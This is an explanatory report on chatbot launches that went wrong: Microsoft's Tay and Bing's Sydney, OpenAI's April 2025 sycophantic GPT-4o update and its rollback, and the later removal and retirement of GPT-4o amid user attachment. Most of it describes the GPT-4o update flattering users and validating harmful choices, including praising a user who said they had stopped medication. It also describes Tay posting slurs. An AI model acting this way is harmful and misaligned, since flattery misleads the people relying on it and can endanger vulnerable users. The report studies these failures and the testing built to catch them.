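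Other evidence makes it plausible that Microsoft rushed the launch. The day after it, Jordi Ribas, another senior executive on Bing, told the Associated Press that there hadn't been enough time to erase the name Sydney from the system. The Journal's sources also said that some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's release, which came while they were still preparing their own chatbot. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the reporter in the WFAE broadcast that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people.

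OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about the state of the model, but did not warn that people would want to have long conversations with Bing about its feelings. Microsoft can therefore fairly claim that its users' behavior surprised it, but its claim to have been surprised by the chatbot's responses is much weaker.

### Tay

Seven years earlier, Microsoft had offered a similar explanation for another chatbot. On 23 March 2016 it released Tay, which wrote like a teenager, on Twitter. Users set out to make it offensive, and it was soon posting racial slurs and calling feminism a "cancer". Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours.

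Two days later Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in a blog post. He wrote that the team had stress-tested Tay, built in filters and run extensive user studies with varied groups. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Lee also argued that developers have to improve such systems with many people, often in public. Scott and Nadella would later make a similar argument about Bing.

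With both Tay and Sydney, an earlier trial in Asia had reassured Microsoft. Lee cited XiaoIce, which about 40 million people in China were using happily, and said Microsoft had wondered whether a similar chatbot would do as well in a very different culture. Parakhin cited an uneventful year of testing in India and Indonesia. Both are examples of what Merton called error, and the second was less excusable because Microsoft had already seen Tay fail.

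Hostile users attacked Tay, and a company can prepare for such attacks by hiring people to think like attackers. Roose was pushing at Bing's limits, but mostly by asking it friendly questions about itself, and many users who meant no harm did the same. Microsoft's red teams had worked on how "adversarial actors" might exploit the system, but that kind of testing may not reveal how a chatbot behaves in a friendly two-hour conversation.

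Microsoft shut Tay down, but it kept Bing running with restrictions and continued to admit new testers. Tay had been an experiment with little money at stake, whereas Bing was Microsoft's best chance in years of taking business from Google. In May 2023 Microsoft dropped the waiting list and opened the new Bing to everyone.

### Building AI "not to be a person"

Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who had led the company's consumer AI division since 2024, published an essay arguing that developers should build AI for people and "not to be a person". He worried about what he called seemingly conscious AI, a system that shows every outward sign of an inner life whether or not it has one. He thought developers could build one within a few years using existing methods, and that many users would then become attached to it or campaign for its rights.

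Suleyman wanted chatbots to avoid claiming feelings such as shame or jealousy, or appealing to users' empathy by claiming to suffer or to want a life of their own. He also proposed building in moments that break the illusion and remind users what they are talking to. Sydney would have failed to meet nearly all of these standards, but his essay focused more on what newer systems with long memories and consistent personalities might do by design than on a system that went wrong in long chats.

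That October, as OpenAI prepared to allow erotic conversations for adults, Suleyman said Microsoft would not provide them. The same week, Microsoft gave Copilot an optional animated face called Mico, which changes expression and colour in response to what the user says.

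## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years after Bing's chatbot alarmed people by insulting them, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation in Khaleej Times. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US government agencies, describes a more worrying exchange. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

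### How training produced the flattery

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI started with a base model, which had learned to predict text, and trained it on examples of ideal replies. It then used reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses to it.
2. OpenAI rates each response using several reward signals. These cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like such answers.
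3. Some signals count for more than others in the overall rating.
4. OpenAI adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write highly rated responses and less likely to write poorly rated ones.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The signal was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and the other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

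OpenAI did not give the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply wins if only the primary signal counts, but if the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the rating, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the frank reply still scores higher on the primary signal.

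The update also included fresher training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* went further, reporting that memory "made the effect even stronger".

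It is not entirely clear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company described the ratings as an ordinary part of how it trains its models, and said that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later it called the thumbs signal an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. They may have played a smaller part in earlier training.

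OpenAI staff gave other explanations. Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour, said that it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback, as Georgetown Law recounts. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer there, said the update had launched with a system prompt (standing instructions, like Bing's metaprompt) that had unintended effects. The instructions may have made the flattery worse, but in its fuller account OpenAI puts most of the blame on training.

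### The emails in March

OpenAI's leaders had a warning about a month before the update. In March 2025, Altman and others began receiving puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the New York Times that this "got it on our radar" as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

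The April update cannot have caused these emails, because OpenAI had not released it yet. The New York Times links them to earlier updates that had made ChatGPT more like a friend and increased its use. OpenAI had few other ways to notice such users. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

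Kwon was speaking months later, but the emails date from before the release. OpenAI's leaders learned from them that some users were having strange and intense conversations, but not how many. The New York Times does not report that anyone raised the emails when OpenAI decided whether to launch the April update.

### Why OpenAI chose HH

Engineers built many versions of the update, each made slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some users in A/B tests. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

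That second result mattered a lot by 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart, and he wanted figures showing whether people found the product worth using. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to count how often people used it. Turley recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging a demonstration by how impressive it was. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying that when users return it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That must often be true, but people also return to someone who flatters them, and a return rate can't distinguish between the two reasons.

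The Model Behavior team, which had spent years making ChatGPT's tone warmer, then gave HH a vibe check. A member told the New York Times that HH seemed off to the team. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This makes the warning more specific than in OpenAI's account, in which sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing. Both could be accurate if the team discussed the problem but never formally objected. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been talking about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", so the people making the decision knew enough to ask what "off" meant.

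OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It had no sycophancy test for releases, so the testers had no score to set against the favourable ones. The company launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe check. That seems right in hindsight, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often its testers find a new model slightly off and turn out to be wrong, which makes it harder to judge how bad the decision was at the time.

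### From release to rollback

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing HH. It expected the change to be "fairly subtle", so it made no effort to announce it in advance.
- **Friday 25 April:** The release was complete. Altman wrote on X that the update had "Improved both intelligence and personality."
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of complaints, OpenAI decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly.
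- **Monday 28 April:** The rollback began, and the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco. Restoring the older version took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** OpenAI published its first explanation, followed on 2 May by the longer one.

Users' complaints almost certainly caused the withdrawal. It came too quickly for a regulator or a court to have forced it, and OpenAI was giving up a version that users had returned to more often in testing. The New York Times calls the episode an embarrassing blow to the company's reputation, so managers probably worried about publicity as well as the people receiving bad advice.

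OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, but this was an imperfect fix. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI went no further back because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Hundreds of millions of people therefore went back to a model that its maker considered too flattering. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The count cannot prove that sycophancy caused each crisis. HH was also public for less than a week, so most of these cases probably involved other versions, and withdrawing HH could have prevented only a few of them.

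### What surprised OpenAI

OpenAI expected people to like HH because the people in its A/B test had liked it. Altman's cheerful post, written before the reaction was clear, is good evidence of that expectation. But users complained right away about unearned praise and being told they were geniuses.

OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". People may prefer the more complimentary of two replies, yet find the compliments tiresome or suspicious by the twentieth. After a public launch, unlike in a small trial, users can also compare the replies they get. If ChatGPT calls someone's business plan brilliant, they have less reason to believe it after seeing the same praise given to soggy cereal.

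Most users may have gone on enjoying HH. The New York Times attributes the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the company did not publish an estimate of how many people disliked HH. If most users did enjoy it, the A/B test measured people's preferences correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to assume that a version people preferred must be good for them.

The other surprise was how people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was "fully recognizing how people have started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice". It said this use had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. Besides flattering people, the April model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is dangerous if they are asking whether to leave a spouse or stop taking a medicine.

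OpenAI was surprised by how many people confided in ChatGPT. It already knew that people confided in chatbots, since its staff had argued in 2020 about vulnerable people confiding in Replika, and by the time of the update it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a study of ChatGPT's emotional effects. But it may well not have known how many of its 500 million weekly users were doing so, partly because it had not checked.

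### The test Anthropic already had

Some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI said it was already working on such tests and needed to speed up.

The answer is credible but does little to excuse OpenAI, because an unfinished test cannot stop a launch and other people's tests were available. Georgetown Law links to two public collections of test questions about sycophancy, one of them Anthropic's. It is uncertain whether either would have detected the problem in HH, because sycophancy takes several forms. A model might avoid changing its answers to match a user's political opinions but still praise every business idea.

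Research had also shown why a signal based on approval was risky. According to Georgetown Law, a 2023 Anthropic study examined preference models, which predict the reply a person would choose. On a set of 266 misconceptions, these models often rated a convincing reply that endorsed the user's mistake above a more accurate one. OpenAI's thumbs signal came from real users, but it carried much the same risk. The company could have anticipated that the signal would push the model toward flattery, though not how strongly once several changes were combined.

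Georgetown Law also suggests that OpenAI had become careless about safety in general. It notes that many safety researchers left in 2024, and cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Haste may have contributed, but none of this evidence is about HH specifically. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test for sycophancy or to listen to the Model Behavior team.

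### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

On 2 May, OpenAI made these commitments:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to experts' hands-on testing.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and get better at measuring whether models followed the Model Spec.
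- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

At the end of July, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was doing any of this, because the company had published only general summaries and had not arranged independent checks.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provided the first numbers. A system card is a public account of how a developer tested a model. OpenAI had scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal, the same technique that had helped cause the fault. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

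OpenAI clearly kept this promise, at least for GPT-5. The improvement is probably too large to be measurement noise, though a model trained to do well on one sycophancy score will tend to look good on similar scores. The A/B test is more persuasive than the fixed prompts because it measured flattery in real conversations, whereas the April test had mainly shown that people liked the replies. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, some users complained that the new model was cold.

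OpenAI also became better at measuring whether its models follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released 596 test prompts covering the whole document as it applies to text, including the parts on personality and tone. Another model grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median grade is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82%, and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously. The prompts are short, simple exchanges, so they are unlikely to reveal flattery that builds up over weeks.

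OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version still directs models not to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should also consider how a user might respond after learning more or thinking longer, without deciding on the user's behalf. OpenAI said it had neglected something similar in April 2025, when it gave too much weight to short-term feedback. But the Model Spec only states OpenAI's aims. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released HH, and it acknowledged in 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

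In at least one important case, OpenAI has kept its promise to announce smaller updates. When it changed ChatGPT's models in August 2026, it published a separate system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which included results that had got worse. In April 2025 it had published only release notes with little detail. Unlike the GPT-5 card, the new card has no heading for sycophancy, the fault that prompted the promise, so outsiders will find it harder to track progress on it.

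There is much less evidence about volunteers and expert judgment. In discussing sycophancy in the GPT-5 card and emotional reliance in the August 2026 card, OpenAI relies on automated tests and trials with ordinary users, and does not mention an alpha phase or what the expert testers thought. OpenAI had promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so this does not break that promise.

The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

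OpenAI's promise to block launches over a model's behaviour is its hardest to check, because a launch that never happens has no system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely. Those tests mainly check whether a model respects security boundaries and stays within its authority when it acts on its own, so a flattering model could pass them.

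The August 2026 update is a closer comparison. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested the model in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with a simulated user designed to be difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers, did about as well as its predecessor on most of these tests but significantly worse on self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users, and it launched the model.

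The 2026 decision superficially resembles the decision to release HH, because in both cases OpenAI put good results from live users ahead of a warning from another kind of test. In 2025 OpenAI had committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good, though it never said that every bad score would block a launch. The 2026 decision had better support in one respect, because the live trial measured harmful replies as well as user satisfaction. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small trial could easily miss a real increase in harmful replies. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

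## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o, 2025–2026

GPT-5 flattered people much less than GPT-4o did, and OpenAI expected users to welcome the change. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said he had thought the new model addressed many of the complaints about GPT-4o, including those about its manner. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy as a joke, which suggests that the people planning the launch did not expect users to grieve for the model.

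### Five days in August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from most users' menus without advance notice. If a user reopened an old GPT-4o conversation, GPT-5 continued it. Developers kept access to the old models through the API, and Turley said that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan kept them too.

The following week, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Heath asked Turley why OpenAI had removed the models all at once. Turley said most people found it confusing to choose between models and had told OpenAI they wanted ChatGPT to choose for them. "They're coming for a product, not a set of models," he said. He also said cost was not the reason.

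Users began protesting on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* quotes someone who was scared to talk to GPT-5 "because it feels like cheating". It also quotes a subscriber with a more practical complaint, who had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and cancelled when all three disappeared overnight.

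Around noon in California on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, and would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. On 12 August he announced on X that all paying users had it again. In the same post, which Willison preserved, he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

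The protest is the most likely cause of this reversal. Turley told Heath that usage and growth looked very good four days after the launch. He said OpenAI was restoring the model anyway, despite the cost of running it, because a product should suit its most demanding users as well as its average ones. Cancellations may still have mattered, since several thousand would barely show in the totals of a service with 700 million weekly users. OpenAI also restored the model only to people who paid, although some free users presumably missed it just as much.

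Daring Fireball was less sympathetic to the protesters. It agreed that paying customers could expect some warning, but thought it unreasonable to expect a company to keep old models available forever when the technology changes every few months. It also asked how different this attachment was from lonely people's addictions to video games.

### What OpenAI had been tracking

Turley told Heath that he was "surprised by the level of attachment people have about a model". According to Platformer, Altman admitted at his dinner with reporters that the company had not considered such relationships. But that same week Altman had written on X that attachment to AI models was "something we've been closely tracking for the past year or so".

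Evidence from before the launch supports Altman's post. The New York Times investigation reports that a new voice mode, introduced in May 2024, prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects its users. Shortly before it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, OpenAI also acknowledged in a post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

Both statements can be true because OpenAI had been watching for a different problem. Turley said the company had long worried about people relying too much on AI, but he was surprised that they felt so strongly about one model, as opposed to ChatGPT as a whole. People attached to ChatGPT should be content when it improves, but the same upgrade takes away the companion of someone attached to GPT-4o. One protester wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

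OpenAI also saw dependence as a harm to reduce and considered GPT-5 better in this respect. Staff tracking dependence would probably have welcomed the replacement of GPT-4o. They had less reason to ask how dependent users would cope with losing it.

The company had foreseen that some people would want to keep particular models, but it assumed they would be professionals. It gave businesses and developers advance notice of removals, and it had insisted on keeping the old models for Pro subscribers. Turley said the mistake was not realising how many "power users" had cheaper plans. That explanation accounts for subscribers who lost tools they used for work, but it fits poorly with those who felt they had lost a best friend.

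The surprise was therefore genuine but fairly narrow. Turley and Altman both spoke after the backlash, and both statements help OpenAI, since tracking attachment sounds responsible and being surprised by it sounds innocent. But both are consistent with what the company did beforehand, including the eulogy and the exception for Pro subscribers.

The surprise was also avoidable. Replika's users had mourned in 2023 when a filter changed their companions, even though the app survived. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco had held a funeral, partly in jest, for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had withdrawn. Platformer pointed out that even fairly weak models had been provoking overwhelming emotions for years, though it conceded that the mourners were easy to dismiss as eccentrics. When a reporter asked Altman whether he had grieved for GPT-4o, he said,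 "I had not an ounce of that," so his own feelings would have been a poor guide to how users would react.

### What the protesters wrote

Many of the protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai collected the English posts on X that included it between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts, which two researchers sorted using ten categories, with close agreement. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. The rest did neither, and most of those fitted none of the ten categories.

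Attachment was about twice as common as practical dependence, but these are percentages of posts, not people. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few people who posted often could have changed the figures considerably. People on X also write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

Lai suspected that the loss of choice had turned individual disappointment into a campaign. One user had written, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." To test this, Lai used software to search posts for words about losing a choice and words about rights, such as consent. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also contained the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to contain the language of friendship and grief.

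That result depends almost entirely on 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Sixteen of these also mentioned rights. The 41 posts that referred to the lost choice more mildly mentioned rights at the same rate as posts that hardly referred to it. Lai treats this pattern as suggestive. Someone who complains of being forced into something is also likely to bring up rights, so the association is weak evidence about what started the campaign. If Lai is right, letting people keep GPT-4o as an option would have prevented much of the political anger in August. The study does not show that a gentler removal would have spared anyone's grief.

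Julian De Freitas, who had led the earlier research on Replika, also studied the reaction to GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the study, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after Replika's 2023 filter and the launch of GPT-5 respectively. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones.

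The smaller increase for ChatGPT makes sense, because most people do not use it as a companion. Even that increase overstates the grief, since someone might post only to complain that GPT-5 was less capable than they had hoped. The researchers therefore also looked for sadness and anger about a loss, and found that both rose after each update. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

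These are word counts, not diagnoses, and people who post on such forums are probably more devoted than the average user. De Freitas expected ordinary users to react less strongly. He said attachment to an AI could give people a sense of security, and he did not consider it harmful in itself. But he worried that it leaves them vulnerable to a company's decisions.

### Safety, warmth and growth

Paying users had GPT-4o back, but it did not always answer their messages. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a system that could send some sensitive messages to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month, users reacted strongly to replies that appeared under GPT-4o's name. Turley explained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that GPT-5 or a slower reasoning model might answer a message on a sensitive or emotional subject. The switch applied to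 one message at a time, so GPT-4o could answer the next one. Users had to ask to find out which model was active.

OpenAI did this because it believed the other models handled such conversations more safely. But the system withheld GPT-4o in the conversations that attached users valued most. Someone who confided in GPT-4o about a bereavement might get a reply in a different style, then find the familiar one again a few minutes later. Replika users had described something similar in 2023, when their companions seemed to turn cold and then briefly recover.

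On 6 November, an OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour was too far from what its developers intended, and added, "I hope it dies soon." He later deleted the post, but Wu found that users had come to cite remarks like this in their case against the company.

OpenAI had hoped ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but early in 2026 it had 910 million. The Information traced the slowdown in growth to the launch of GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o and less of an advance than they had expected. Turley's "Code Orange" in October and the memo that set a target for daily users came during this slowdown.

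In August, Turley had told Heath that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise the time people spent on ChatGPT, and that chasing short-term figures usually ruins a product. The October memo did not strictly contradict him, because its target was for daily users rather than time spent. But people who feel close to a chatbot are likely to come back every day, so the target gave OpenAI a reason to want more such users.

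OpenAI's next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had warmer personalities. With GPT-5, the company had offered a few preset personalities, including a terse one called Robot. Now users could pick a base style such as Friendly and separately adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. OpenAI's leaders told investors that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had revived growth. They may have been right, but warmth was not the only change. Business Today (2026) reports that growth resumed after a "code red" in December, when OpenAI set aside several other projects to improve ChatGPT.

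Paying users and the growth target both pushed OpenAI towards a warmer ChatGPT, while its safety work aimed to reduce emotional reliance. OpenAI tried to do both by making the tone adjustable and sending emotional messages to models it trusted more. That compromise assumes people can enjoy a chatbot's warmth without becoming attached to it. This is probably true for most people, but a consistent, friendly manner also encourages attachment.

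### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that its newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. It added that retiring old models would let it concentrate on those most people used.

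Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and users received fifteen days. That was much better than no notice, but in August Platformer had argued that people needed at least several months to switch models.

The 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o could have been a lot of people, though OpenAI did not give a number. If half of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users opened ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be about 455,000 people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted them, the share was higher among people who had the option. OpenAI had also given subscribers reasons to stop choosing GPT-4o by making GPT-5 the default and letting other models answer emotional messages.

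OpenAI cannot have been surprised by users' attachment this time, because it wrote in the announcement that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users" and that it had not made the decision lightly. Having learned to expect this reaction, it prepared a replacement, gave notice and explained its reasons, but it still retired the model.

The preparations did not prevent another protest. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts. Daily activity peaked around the retirement in February, at a higher level than the previous August's peak.

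Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model people were mourning, to sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the way OpenAI had treated it, and each post could have up to two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
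| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Relationships came first on this list, but that doesn't show that attachment had grown since Lai's study. Lai's 27% was a share of all posts, and Wu's figure is 15% when measured roughly the same way. The two researchers also used different categories, so even these percentages are hard to compare.

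Wu's larger sample has some of the same weaknesses as Lai's. The average account posted almost ten times, and people who were happy to switch had no reason to use the hashtag. The software could not assign 23% of the classifiable posts to any main theme. The study is still useful for showing how little the protesters wanted a substitute. Only 2% of the posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them, whereas OpenAI had based its plan on offering a better replacement.

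Some people tried to take their companions with them. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes users writing standing instructions for how a companion should behave, partly to protect it from model updates. Others could turn to the API, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the version of GPT-4o that gave developers ChatGPT's latest updates. The newest remaining version dated from November 2024, so a companion rebuilt on it might not behave as its user remembered.

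OpenAI could have done more to help people through the loss. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied online communities of people with AI companions and found that reactions to an ending depended on whom users held responsible, how final it seemed, and how human they considered the companion. It also found that no platform had deliberately designed a way for such relationships to end. Lai's suggestions had included archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

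### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same 14 conversations, each with ten user messages scripted by a clinical psychologist, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and falling in love with a chatbot. They ran every conversation five times with each model and used an AI model to score the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) on several measures.

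| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but two other differences were not. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising that someone was in danger, but more willing to give advice that a professional should give.

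Some serious failures do not show in the averages. In one conversation, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis averaged 3.6 on the second and third messages, and in two of the five runs it missed the crisis altogether at that stage. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. These results give some support to OpenAI's decision to send sensitive messages to other models, although the company had made that decision months earlier and may not have used GPT-5-mini for them.

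Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o because its replies varied more. In their account, it occasionally wrote something strikingly perceptive, and users remembered those replies and forgot the mediocre ones. Their own data do not support this very well, because the empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more and nobody started a comparable movement to save it. They attribute the difference to o4-mini being mainly for developers, but ChatGPT offered it too.

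The study also has limits that matter for the protesters' claim. The researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference users had noticed. They tested the models through the API, without the memories and shared history that a ChatGPT user might have built up over a year. GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, so subscribers who complained about GPT-5 were mostly using a different one. No human experts checked the scores, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring software.

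OpenAI accepted that people preferred GPT-4o's warmth and changed its newer models in response. Those models were most likely about as good as GPT-4o at acknowledging someone's feelings but sounded different when they did. For a person who had talked to GPT-4o every night for a year, that difference could matter more than how well a model scored on empathy.

### The adult version and the lawsuits

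When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also said it was making progress on a version of ChatGPT for adults. Altman had promised in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company planned to introduce the feature that December, then postponed it to early 2026.

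In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved ChatGPT's erotic feature. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. The company's advisers warned that sexual conversations could lead to unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission. Engineers had trouble stopping the models from producing illegal scenarios, and the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. Some investors thought the likely profit was too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation.

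OpenAI said it would first carry out long-term research on explicit conversations and "emotional attachments". The company was now considering attachment before a launch, which it had not done when it removed GPT-4o. Its advisers' warning may not have been decisive, though, because an age check that misjudges one user in ten would have been a serious obstacle even if no user had ever become attached to a chatbot. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

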